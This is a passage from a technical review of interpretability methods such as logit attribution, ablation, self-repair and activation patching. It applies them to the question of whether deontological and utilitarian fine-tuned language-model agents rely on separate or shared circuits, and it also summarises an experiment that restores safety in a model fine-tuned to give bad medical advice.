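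LoRA adapters usually do not change the unembedding vectors or gains, in which case DLA measures both agents along the same direction. But σ can still differ: if one agent's final vector is 25 per cent longer, every component's DLA is a fifth smaller, even for components whose output has not changed. It is therefore worth comparing the shares before and after dividing by σ.

### What changes in Gemma 2

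Many transformers normalise only the input to each layer and the final vector. Gemma 2 also normalises the output of every attention layer and every MLP before adding it to the residual stream. The stream is still an exact sum, but its terms are the normalised outputs.

The heads in a layer share one normalisation, so removing one head can change how much the others contribute. Suppose two heads write vectors at right angles, one of length 3 and one of length 4. Their combined length is 5. If the normalisation scales this to 1, the heads contribute lengths of 0.6 and 0.8. Removing the longer vector means the normalisation scales the shorter one from 3 to 1, so that head's contribution grows from 0.6 to 1 although its output is the same. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the layer's scale at its original value, or by making the change after the normalisation. To calculate a head's DLA,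 they need the layer's original scale and gains as well as those of the final normalisation.

The extra normalisation also limits how an adapter can strengthen a component. Doubling the whole output of an MLP in Gemma 2 has practically no effect, because the normalisation halves it again. An adapter that leaves the normalisation gains alone can change what the MLP adds to the residual stream only by changing the direction of the MLP's output or how that output varies between inputs. So the size of a weight change is a poor measure of how strongly an agent uses a component.

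Gemma 2 also limits its final logits with a step called soft-capping:

capped logit = 30 · tanh(raw logit / 30)

The cap never changes which action scores higher, but it shrinks differences between large logits. Raw logits of 5 and 1 become about 4.95 and 1.00, so a difference of 4 stays close to 4. Raw logits of 24 and 20 become about 19.9 and 17.5, and the same difference shrinks to 2.4. A component that raises both actions' logits equally can therefore change the capped difference, even though it leaves the raw difference unchanged.

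The contributions from direct logit attribution add up to the logit difference before the cap, but patching results taken from the model's ordinary output use logits after the cap. A researcher comparing the two methods should use the raw logits for both, and keep the capped logits for calculating how likely the agent is to cooperate.

### When a label spans several tokens

If Tennant and colleagues' labels split before the digit, the probability of a whole label is the probability of "action" times that of the digit, and the shared part cancels:

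log P(action1) − log P(action2) = logit("1") − logit("2")

Researchers can therefore add "action" to the end of the prompt and use the unembedding vectors for "1" and "2" in DLA. But the model may have computed its choice one position earlier and used an attention head to copy it to the "action" position, so patching should cover both positions.

If the labels began with different tokens, the first token would mostly determine the choice. Scoring the complete labels would mean adding log-probabilities from several positions, each with its own residual vector and preceding text, so the simple sum used in direct logit attribution would no longer account for the whole score. The easiest solution is to measure the first token where the labels differ.

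Several tokens, such as "True" and "true", can express the same answer, so Ahmad and colleagues average the logits over a set of tokens for each answer. Direct logit attribution still works because averaging the logits is the same as using the average of the unembedding vectors.

### Removing a component, and what makes up for it

Ablation removes a component's normal contribution. Zero ablation replaces its output with zeros, mean ablation with its average over many prompts, and resample ablation with its output on some other prompt. Unlike patching between two matched prompts, zero ablation can reveal a component that pushes toward cooperation on every prompt, and the utilitarian agent may rely on such a component. Zero ablation also picks up components that the model needs to understand the prompt or answer in the right format, so a large effect alone doesn't identify a moral mechanism.

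A small effect is also hard to interpret, because later layers can compensate for an ablated component. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers in a model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family while it completed factual statements, and later layers often offset much of the damage. They called this the Hydra effect; others call it self-repair. Some later attention layers contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs, which normally reduce the leading answer's logit, reduced it less. Together these changes restored about 70 per cent of the logit reduction caused by ablating middle layers.

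Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads, across several model families and on general text. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is the difference, −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from prompt to prompt, and removing a head sometimes raised the right answer's logit.

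Part of self-repair is an arithmetic effect of the final normalisation. Removing a head often shortens the final vector, which lowers σ and so scales up the contributions of the remaining components. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair to this rescaling, and advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to hold the final normalisation fixed.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides the repair into three parts: heads that stop suppressing the answer, other components that contribute more, and the final normalisation. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the repair totalled 0.97 logits, 0.51 of which came from other components contributing more.

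Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like repair was there all along. They studied models judging statements true or false, including the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict. Instead of deleting that signal, they turned it down gradually, passing through zero and on to the opposite verdict. Most of the later neurons and directions they tracked responded along a straight line:

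contribution = baseline + γ · λ

Here λ is the strength of the original signal, from 1 (normal) to −1 (reversed), and γ is fixed. Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A unit with a negative slope opposes the signal in the intact model, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition, without any backup needing to switch on. The sample included only units whose output favoured words for truth or falsity, so the proportion of negative slopes may not hold for components in general.

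Self-repair can make the moral agents' circuits look more separate than they are. Suppose both agents use head A, but only the utilitarian agent has another head that can replace it. Ablating A would disrupt the deontological agent and barely affect the utilitarian one, so A would seem specific to deontological reasoning.

One remedy is to remove the main heads first and then test the rest again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ranks each component by how much its effect grows after that first removal. In the name-copying circuit of GPT-2 small, removing the three main heads changed the margin between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight known backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added up.

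Given a random backup head and a random unrelated head, their method ranked the backup higher 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40 per cent when the method started from the wrong three heads, so the researcher needs to know the main components in advance.

### Patching part of a component's output

A head or an MLP can carry several kinds of information at once, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction within its output. For a direction v of length 1, patching from prompt 1 into prompt 2 gives

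patched output = output₂ + (p₁ − p₂) · v

where p₁ and p₂ are the lengths of the two outputs along v. This makes it tempting to search for a "duty direction" by adjusting v until the patch flips the agent's choice.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how such a search can go wrong. Their toy network takes a number x and produces the hidden values x, 0 and x. Its output is 0 times the first value plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals x. In normal use, only the third value affects the output.

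Running the network on 5 and on 1 gives hidden values of (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). The output is twice the second value plus the third, so the first value has no effect, and the second is normally always 0. Patching from the first run into the second along a direction that mixes the first two values equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have copied the input perfectly, but it changed the output by using the difference in the first value to change the second from 0 to 2.

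Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the proposed test for illusions also rejects correct explanations. The test removes the part of v that later weights ignore and checks whether the patch still works. When the test is applied to the third hidden value, which everyone agrees is the right one, the output falls from 5 to 1.8, so it is classed as an illusion. Wu and colleagues also point out that in Makelov and colleagues' main language-model experiment, patches in the MLP layers produced the intended answer at most 4.2 per cent of the time, which they see as a failure to find any relevant structure.

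The reply shows that the test is too strict, but the toy patch still produces its result through a pathway the network never uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) narrows this concern by separating harmless changes to a model's internal state from those that activate hidden pathways. It recommends reporting how unusual the patched state is and repeating the patch in other contexts. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a related failure, in which the search combines a direction that only distinguishes the inputs with another that can steer the output.

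Patching the whole vector as well is a useful check. In one case in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching a single learned direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7 per cent, while replacing the entire residual vector reduced it by 123.6 per cent. When patching one direction has more effect than patching the whole vector, the direction works as an intervention, but the model probably doesn't rely on it to that degree.

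### Patching between two models

Cross-model patching runs two models on the same prompt and copies a component's output from one into the other. It assumes that matching components still write in roughly the same directions, which is likely for models tuned from the same base model. Loos and Eberle's experiment with stored vectors, described earlier, was a large-scale version of this method.

In August 2026 an independent researcher posted a more selective experiment on an online forum. It used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and a copy fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter to give bad medical advice. The researcher tried to make the copy safe again by replacing as few of its activations as possible with the original's.

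The researcher divided the model into 1,008 units (784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP layers) and selected the 200 whose weights the adapter had changed most. The researcher patched each of these individually and scored it on multiple-choice medical questions, using a set of science questions to check for general damage. The researcher then added the best units one at a time, keeping each only if it improved the medical score without lowering the science score too much. The search ended with 17 heads, all between layers 12 and 19.

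A separate language model then rated the written answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which version had produced them.

| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Bad-advice model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Bad-advice model with 17 heads pasted | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Bad-advice model with one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Bad-advice model with safe examples in its prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |

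Pasting in fewer than 2 per cent of the units restored nearly all of the original model's safety. Repeating the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original Llama. But the first attempt on Llama barely worked, and the researcher succeeded only after loosening the limit on changes to the science score. The study used one random seed and few questions, so the exact counts could easily change.

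Patching the 17 heads raised the medical score by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random units. It also raised the science score by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so part of the medical gain may come from a general shift toward right answers.

Another test shows that logits alone can mislead. The researcher took the average difference between the two models' internal states and added it to the original model. The logit margin between safe and unsafe multiple-choice answers fell from 25.1 to −0.2, as if the model had become unsafe. Yet 9 of its 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 12 after adding a random direction of the same size. This matters a good deal for models such as An and Du's, which write out their reasoning first, and less for agents that answer with one label, because their logit difference directly sets how likely each move is.

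The adapter mainly targeted MLP layers, yet all 17 units that the search kept were heads. Across the units, the size of the weight change and the effect on behaviour were slightly negatively correlated (−0.167). The researcher's explanation is that training built no new mechanisms and only rearranged those the model already had. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the heads may be passing on the effects of changed MLPs. A head's output depends on everything before it, so pasting in the original model's output also brings in the work of that model's earlier layers. *Weight Patching* (2026), which also compares paired models on the same input, describes activation patching as locating where a signal takes effect, including places that only route or combine it. Swapping one component's adapter weights, instead of its activations, would test more directly where training made the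 change.

To compare the moral agents, researchers should again use prompts where the opponent has just defected. Suppose the utilitarian agent's logit difference is 2.0 and the deontological agent's is −1.0. Researchers can copy the utilitarian agent's components into the deontological agent one at a time and apply the same recovery formula, with the utilitarian agent's score as the clean value. They can then copy in the other direction, which the forum study did not do with its 17 heads. Comparing the agents with each other as well as with the base model also filters out much of what both learned about the answer format.

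When both agents cooperate on a prompt, activation patching has almost no difference in their outputs to recover, whether or not their circuits are the same. Measuring how much of their circuits two agents share requires an overlap score and a baseline to compare it with. A list of the heads that carry the difference between them isn't enough, even on the best prompts.

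## The case that each framework gets its own pathway

In psychology, Joshua Greene's dual-process model holds that intuitive emotional responses drive most deontological judgements, while controlled reasoning supports consequentialist ones, as *Moral judgment as information processing* explains. He started from two cases in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers. Most people accept flipping a switch to send it toward one worker instead, but reject pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop it. According to *Contextual and Perceptual Brain Processes Underlying Moral Cognition*, utilitarian answers go with longer response times and more activity in brain areas linked to deliberation, and deontological answers with more activity in areas linked to emotion. The main objection, from the philosopher Guy Kahane in *On the Wrong Track* (2012), is that Greene confuses the content of a judgement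 with the process behind it. In these dilemmas the utilitarian answer is also the counterintuitive one, so the extra deliberation may come from overriding an intuition, regardless of which theory the answer supports.

The argument for separate pathways in language models has two premises. The first is that pretraining on human text already gives a model different machinery for thinking about duties and about outcomes. The second is that fine-tuning mostly strengthens what a model can already do. If both are true, a penalty for breaking a rule will strengthen the machinery for duties, a reward for total payoff will strengthen the machinery for outcomes, and the two agents will come to depend on different components. Most of the published evidence comes from single prompted models, so it is about the effects of pretraining.

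### Blocking one branch

The most direct evidence comes from *Where Paths Split*, by Chenchen Yuan, Zheyu Zhang and Gjergji Kasneci. They looked for layers where the same attention heads feed two different sets of MLP units, one for each framework, and then blocked the heads' signal to one of the sets. (A unit is one of the thousands of values an MLP computes before combining them into its output.) They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and Yi-1.5-6B-Chat, three small chat models from 2023 and 2024 with 1,024 attention heads each.

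To find the heads, they trained a probe, a simple linear model, on each head's output at the end of a prompt to predict the right answers in ETHICS, a benchmark of moral questions. They did this once with 18,200 deontology questions and once with 13,700 utilitarianism questions. A head counted as relevant to a framework if its probe's predictions correlated with the right answers above a cut-off (0.40 in Llama). Heads relevant to both frameworks counted as shared.

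To find each framework's units, they took the unembedding vector for the first token of its name ("deontology" or "utilitarianism") and calculated the vector's dot product with each unit's input weights, without using any moral questions. Units that scored well above their layer's average counted as belonging to that framework. They called a layer a branch point if it had at least one shared head and its two sets of units differed.

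To favour utilitarianism, the method recomputes the MLP at each branch point with the shared heads' output set to zero. It uses the recomputed values only for units that belong to deontology alone, and every other unit keeps its normal value. The method is close to path patching, but it replaces the heads' output with zeros instead of their output from another run.

Yuan and colleagues tested the models on 495 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model had to give a verdict and then a one-sentence reason starting with "From a" and the name of one of the two frameworks. The table shows the average share of the probability for that name that went to "utilitarianism" rather than "deontology".

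| Model | No gating | Deontological branch blocked | Utilitarian branch blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 62% | 84% | 20% |
| Vicuna | 81% | 61% | 15% |
| Yi | 58% | 89% | 16% |

In Llama and Yi, blocking either branch pushed the model toward the other framework, a pattern that general damage to the model would not easily produce. Llama behaved the same way on a second set of everyday dilemmas, where its utilitarian figure rose from 43 per cent to 68 with the deontological branch blocked and fell to 6 with the utilitarian branch blocked. Vicuna is a problem for the method, because blocking its deontological branch lowered the figure by 20 points when it should have raised it. The paper describes this as a milder response, although the change was in the wrong direction.

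The paper lists 228 shared heads for Llama, 268 for Vicuna and 257 for Yi, roughly a quarter of each model's heads. It doesn't list the heads that passed for only one framework, so readers can't tell whether most of the heads that passed were shared. The counts also depend on the cut-offs, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.57.

The paper reports that, for each framework, between 15 and 26 per cent of the MLP units in an average layer belong to that framework alone. But the cut-off largely fixes these numbers in advance. In Llama it was half a standard deviation above the average, and about 31 per cent of values in any bell-shaped distribution lie above that point. Llama's two sets contain 30.6 and 30.3 per cent of the units. Two unrelated sets of that size would share about 9.3 per cent of the layer's units, and these two share 9.9 per cent. The "deontological" and "utilitarian" units are therefore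 about as distinct as the units for two unrelated words would be. The evidence that the model treats ethics specially comes only from the effect of blocking these units, not from the unit counts.

That effect is also hard to interpret, because Yuan and colleagues chose the units by how well they matched a framework's name and then measured success by the probability of the same name. Blocking units that respond to "deontology" could make the model less likely to write the word without changing how it reasons. The model also names a framework only after giving its verdict, and Yuan and colleagues don't report whether blocking the units changed any verdicts.

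Two further tests suggest that the method changes more than a word. In the first, human raters found that the justification matched the named framework in 81 per cent of Llama's answers and 85 per cent of Vicuna's. In the second, Llama could answer only "A" or "B" when asked whether respecting rights or maximising welfare should take priority. It went from always choosing rights to always choosing welfare as the researchers changed the setting. However, that test used a fuller version of the method, which also adjusts the residual stream along a pair of learned directions, so gating alone may not have the same effect. There was also no control run that blocked units chosen with a pair of unrelated words.

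Even at face value, the result only partly supports the separate-pathways view. Both frameworks use the same heads and MLP layers, and they differ only in which units they use inside those layers. Here, a component is a whole head or a whole MLP, so the branches lie inside shared components. A researcher who patched whole MLPs in the two moral agents could completely miss a split of this kind.

### Two directions that are not two theories

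Shi found two nearly independent directions. Questions about rules and questions about consequences lie at opposite ends of the first, the framing direction, so duty and consequences do not have a direction each. The second tracks whether the right answer is "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

Shi paired each kind of question with each right answer, giving four groups of 180 training examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, an example's position along the framing direction correlated at 0.90 with the kind of question and 0.03 with the right answer. For the answer direction, the correlations were 0.02 and 0.86. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

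The positions along the two directions were almost uncorrelated, at 0.03 in Qwen. Much of this comes from the balanced design, which makes framing and answer unrelated in the data, so two accurate detectors of them can't be strongly correlated either. The accuracy of both detectors is more informative than the low correlation. A model that treated any mention of a rule as a reason to forbid would need only one scale of strictness, and Shi's results are evidence against such a model.

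Shi also tested whether the framing direction affects judgement by adding it to Qwen's residual stream, a technique called steering. This moved the logit difference between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" about 2.3 times as far as random directions did. The sign of the shift is less clear. For rule-framed questions where the right answer was "acceptable", the shift was +2.0 in the main test but −1.1 in a later sweep across layers, at the same layer and steering strength.

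Removing the two directions had almost no selective effect, so the model does not depend on them. Shi suggests that the model may store the same information in several places. Another possibility is that the model normally makes little use of these directions, even though a strong enough push along them changes the output.

Shi tested pathways directly by steering along one direction and then the other, at two different layers, and then repeating this in the opposite order. If the two effects shared machinery, they should interfere, and the order should matter. The order made a difference of 0.72 on average, compared with 0.92 for pairs of random directions, and Shi reads this as consistent with independent pathways. But about 8% of random pairs interfered even less. The test also concerns independence between the framing of a question and its answer, so even a stronger result would be little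 evidence about duty and utility.

On neutral prompts, which favoured neither framing, Shi found essentially no correlation (−0.06) between the model's position along the framing direction and the style of reasoning it went on to use. This is Shi's most relevant finding for game-playing agents, because the prompt in Tennant and colleagues' game doesn't mention duties or welfare either, so there is no particular reason to expect that the rewards in that game acted on this direction.

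### From directions to components

Other studies have found separable directions for a wider range of moral concerns. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used moral foundations theory from psychology, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They studied seven pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned version of each. To get a direction for care, for example, they averaged the model's internal state over short scenarios about care and subtracted the average over other scenarios.

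They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In all 35 combinations of pretrained model and foundation, the direction could tell posts about the foundation from comparison posts, but the threshold was modest: it had to rank a pair of posts, one of each kind, correctly more than 55 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. In 68 of 70 combinations, steering the model along a direction changed its answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering.

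Instruction tuning made the care foundation much more separable in Llama-3.1-8B but made all five foundations less separable in Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues call this selective rewiring, but they measured directions rather than the connections between components, so their results aren't evidence for the rerouting view. They do show that the distinctions between foundations exist before instruction tuning, as the argument for separate pathways requires. A shared circuit whose strengths change with training would also fit these results.

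The foundations also don't correspond to the two ethical theories, since a utilitarian and a deontologist can both care about harm.

A more general problem with inferring separate pathways from separate directions is that one component can write in many directions. Suppose an MLP adds (3, 0) to the residual stream when the prompt mentions a promise and (0, 2) when it mentions lives saved. The two vectors are perpendicular, and a probe could tell them apart perfectly, but disabling that one MLP would remove both. Conversely, two unrelated heads can write along the same direction.

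One would also expect the directions for any two unrelated concepts to be nearly perpendicular. The usual measure of the angle between two directions is the cosine, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream, which has 3,584 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A clear departure from zero is therefore more informative than a value near it.

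Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found such a departure in small open models from the research institute Ai2, using six foundations, with liberty as the sixth. The directions were distinct, but their average cosine was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for non-moral concepts put through the same procedure. The foundations therefore seem to share something, though Reblitz-Richardson notes that it might be emotional weight rather than anything specifically moral.

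One of the models was a mixture of experts, in which each layer has 64 small MLPs, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token. If moral concerns had their own components, experts would be a natural place to find them. The six directions were about as distinct in this model as in an ordinary one, but an earlier study by the same author had found that the moral signal was spread evenly across the experts. That study compared only moral text with neutral text, so loyalty and fairness, for example, could still depend on different experts. Still, the model had separable directions but showed no sign of separate moral components.

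### Where a probe can read the framework

Several groups have tried to locate ethical frameworks by layer. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked models to work through moral questions in four steps. For each step, another language model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, including deontology and utilitarianism, according to how much the step drew on each. The researchers then trained probes to predict this division from the residual stream at the end of the step. The probes worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B and layer 17 of 81 in Qwen2.5-72B.

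The peaks are shallow, so they are weak evidence that each model keeps its ethical frameworks in a particular place. In Llama, 26 layers did almost as well as the best one, and in Qwen, 14 did. Even the best probes improved by about 17 to 22 per cent on a simple baseline that used only how the theories were usually divided at each step. More importantly, each probe uses a single layer to distinguish all five theories, so even a sharp peak would show only where they are easiest to tell apart, not that deontology and utilitarianism are in different parts of the network.

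A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds, and Konrad and colleagues' pretrained model is an example. In this experiment the model had just written the step, so the probe may have picked up traces of words such as "duty" or "consequences" rather than the process that led the model to choose them.

Huang and colleagues also steered the models at the layers where the probes worked best. They measured the difference in accuracy between answers that kept to one theory and answers that switched. With steering, this difference rose from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen but fell from 1.3 points to slightly below zero in Llama. Only the steered models were compressed, so compression may explain some of the change. These results show that intervening at those layers can have an effect, but not that either framework depends on those layers.

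The models' written reasoning suggests that any separate pathways would rarely work alone. The leading theory changed at 55 to 58 per cent of the transitions between steps, and only 16 to 18 per cent of answers kept to one theory throughout. When Huang and colleagues required a single theory, average accuracy fell from 61 to 53 per cent. These findings describe what models write, as classified by another model, and are compatible with either separate or shared internal machinery. But they make it less natural to think of a model as switching between two moral modes. An agent that learns to favour one framework may be changing how much it draws on each.

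### Different training, different mechanisms

The argument for separate pathways also needs evidence that training can make copies of one model rely on different components. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026), which trained three copies of each of three pretrained models to refuse harmful requests. One copy learned to imitate example answers, another to imitate answers that came with written reasoning, and the third to prefer the better answer in a pair.

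Nguyen and colleagues compared the copies by extracting the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts and by patching individual heads and MLPs. In all three model families, the copy that learned from written reasoning had the most distinctive direction. The components with the largest effects also varied between objectives, and in some families so did the balance between heads and MLPs. So copies that start from the same weights and learn the same broad task can depend on different parts. This is the best support for the separate-pathways view, and unlike most of the evidence above, it concerns trained models.

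This is still some way from showing that different rewards would have the same effect. The two kinds of imitation training used matching data, but preference training needed pairs of answers, so it used a different, smaller set. Nguyen and colleagues also used the same random seed throughout, so it is hard to know how much two copies trained in the same way would differ by chance. Some of the rankings of important components were unstable even within one copy. The circuits also differed between model families, and no objective had a single circuit that appeared in all of them.

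The moral agents also differ less from each other than these copies do. Writing out reasoning before deciding is a different task from answering directly, and that alone could change which components matter. Tennant and colleagues' agents differ only in the reward formula. Their LoRA adapters also restrict what training can change, whereas Nguyen and colleagues updated all the weights. The internal differences between the moral agents are therefore probably smaller.

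Whether fine-tuning produces separate circuits may depend heavily on how the model was pretrained. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) tested this in very small models that learned two copying tasks. With an imbalanced pretraining curriculum, activation patching showed that one task relied more on the second attention layer's keys (the vectors that help determine which tokens the layer attends to), while the other relied more on the second layer's MLP. With a balanced curriculum, restoring the keys alone recovered both tasks.

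The researchers then fine-tuned the models to refuse only one of the tasks. Models with more entangled circuits were more likely to refuse the other task as well, which suggests that fine-tuning built on the circuits formed in pretraining. Copying is far simpler than moral judgement, but the experiment shows that the same pair of tasks can have either separate or shared circuits in the same kind of network. If moral training works similarly, two agents tuned from Gemma could develop separate circuits, while two tuned from another base model with the same rewards could share one.

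## The case that both frameworks share one circuit with different weights

The best theoretical reason to expect a shared circuit comes from how reinforcement learning uses a reward. At the start of training, the deontological and utilitarian agents are the same network, and their rewards push its weights in much the same direction.

### What the first updates change

Write Δ for the logit difference on some prompt and p for the probability that the model cooperates. If the model can only cooperate or defect, the average update on that prompt is

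update ∝ (r_cooperate − r_defect) · p(1 − p) · ∇Δ

Here ∇Δ is the gradient, the direction of weight change that raises Δ fastest. It depends on the model and the prompt, while the reward affects only the number in front. On a prompt where both rewards favour cooperation, then, both agents' first updates change the same heads and MLPs in the same proportions and differ only in size. (PPO also limits each step, which complicates this a little.)

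Summed over many prompts, the two agents' updates can point in different directions. In Tennant and colleagues' game, the deontological agent's incentive to cooperate is +3 after the opponent cooperates and 0 after the opponent defects, while the utilitarian agent's is +2 in both cases. Suppose the two cases are equally common and their gradients have equal length. If the gradients point the same way, because the same change raises the score of "action1" in both cases, the agents' total updates do too. If the gradients are at right angles, the total updates are proportional to (3, 0) and (2, 2), which still have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

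LoRA strengthens the argument. Suppose a layer already pushes toward cooperation by writing along a direction v of length 1. To multiply that push by 1 + s, training needs only

W′ = W + s · v(vᵀW)

This is a rank-one change, the smallest an adapter can make. A new circuit would need matching changes in several layers, and one change might not lower the loss until the others were in place. Strengthening an existing part, however, lowers the loss from the first step.

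Low rank is evidence against new machinery, but not against new connections. Changing W to W + s · vaᵀ is also a rank-one update, and it can make the layer respond to any input direction a, so adding a connection takes no more rank than strengthening one. Low rank is also weaker evidence against new machinery when the rank is 64 and the adapter covers every layer, because an update that large has plenty of room to build it.

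The argument also applies mainly to the first steps of training. As p approaches 1 on the prompts where both agents should cooperate, p(1 − p) approaches 0 and the model stops learning from those prompts. Any further learning comes from the other prompts, where the rewards differ.

Finally, a base model may have several mechanisms that can raise cooperation. If so, the two agents could reuse different ones. A shared circuit therefore requires both reuse and one mechanism in the base model that suits both rewards.

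### Evidence of reuse from other tasks

The best-known evidence of reuse comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether models could track the contents of seven boxes. Each model read a list such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and completed "Box F contains the". The paper compared LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna was fine-tuned on user conversations, Goat on arithmetic problems through a LoRA adapter, and FLoat on the same problems without an adapter. None was fine-tuned on the box task, but training on arithmetic raised accuracy on it from 66 to 82 per cent.

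Path patching identified 72 attention heads in LLaMA that together pick out the right object. The same 72 heads were then tested in every model by replacing every other head's output with its average.

| Model | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads only | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

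Random sets of the same number of heads scored almost zero. The groups of heads also performed the same functions in every model: some computed the position of the right object, others passed the position on, and others fetched the object. Prakash and colleagues used cross-model patching to copy the outputs of the fetching heads from Goat or FLoat into LLaMA, which raised LLaMA's accuracy to the tuned model's level.

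This is close to what the shared-circuit view predicts, and it holds for a LoRA-tuned model. But when Prakash and colleagues searched Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72. In Goat, the original heads account for 7 of the 16 percentage points that training added, and the other 9 depend on the extra heads. Two moral agents could likewise keep the same circuit from their base model and each add different heads to it.

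An older study, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), looked for reuse between two superficially different tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model. One was the name-copying task described earlier. In the other, the model had to give the colour of one object from a list of coloured objects. Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, 25 (78 per cent) mattered for both. Two sets of that size chosen at random would share about two of the model's 384 heads. However, Merullo and colleagues point to a number-comparison task whose published circuit shares essentially no heads with the name-copying one.

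The model got only 49.6 per cent of the colours right. Four heads that suppress wrong names in the first task were active in the second, but they didn't focus on the wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend equally to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7 per cent without causing any new mistakes. The heads that copy the answer then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name-copying circuit.

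So a small adjustment to a few shared heads can greatly change behaviour. But this adjustment changed where the heads attended, not the strength of their output, so it fits a change in connections at least as well as a change in weights. The result also comes from a single model that had not been retrained.

Later work on trained models is mixed. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues mapped how models represent personality traits such as sycophancy, and found that the layout of the traits stayed highly stable even after narrow fine-tuning had made a model broadly harmful. But Nguyen and colleagues' three copies came to depend on different components when their training objectives differed. So reuse is common, but different training can still lead to different circuits.

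### One subspace, several directions

Whether the base model has one mechanism for both frameworks also matters for the moral agents. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes for five kinds of ethics in six models. Deontology probes partly worked on questions about virtue, but probes for commonsense morality failed badly on questions about justice. This is evidence against a single scale of acceptability, because with only one scale, a probe for one kind of ethics should work on all the others. Some of the difference in results came from the benchmark's templates, because the probes partly relied on surface features of the wording.

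A larger study went beyond probes and tested which directions affect the models' judgements. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 13 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and six moral systems, among them deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. It starts from two opposite possibilities, that each framework has its own subspace or that all of them collapse onto one axis of endorsement, meaning approval. (A subspace is a set of directions together with all their mixtures, as a flat sheet is within a room.)

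The moral signal that the models use lies in one shared "endorsement subspace" with only a few dimensions. Each moral system has its own direction in that subspace, so the systems are distinguishable. Yet one system's direction can substitute for another's, though it works better for some targets than for others.

In its basic form, a substitution test has five steps:

1. Find a direction for each framework, for example by comparing the model's internal states on different kinds of moral text.
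2. On deontological questions, change the internal state along the deontological direction and record how far the model's judgement moves.
3. Ask the same questions again, but make a change of the same size along the utilitarian direction.
4. Divide the utilitarian direction's effect by the deontological direction's effect. A result of 1 means that it substitutes fully, and 0 that it doesn't substitute at all. Random directions give a baseline.
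5. Repeat the test on utilitarian questions with the roles reversed, because substitution may work better one way than the other.

Two directions can differ and still be interchangeable, as a toy example shows. Suppose the subspace has two dimensions, with deontology at (0.8, 0.6) and utilitarianism at (0.8, −0.6). Their cosine is only 0.28, so a probe could easily tell them apart. If the later layers use only the first coordinate on deontological questions, both directions have an effect of 0.8, and the utilitarian one can fully replace the deontological one. But suppose that on utilitarian questions the later layers use the first coordinate minus half the second. The utilitarian direction then has an effect of 1.1 and the deontological one an effect of 0.5, which makes the deontological direction less than half as effective.

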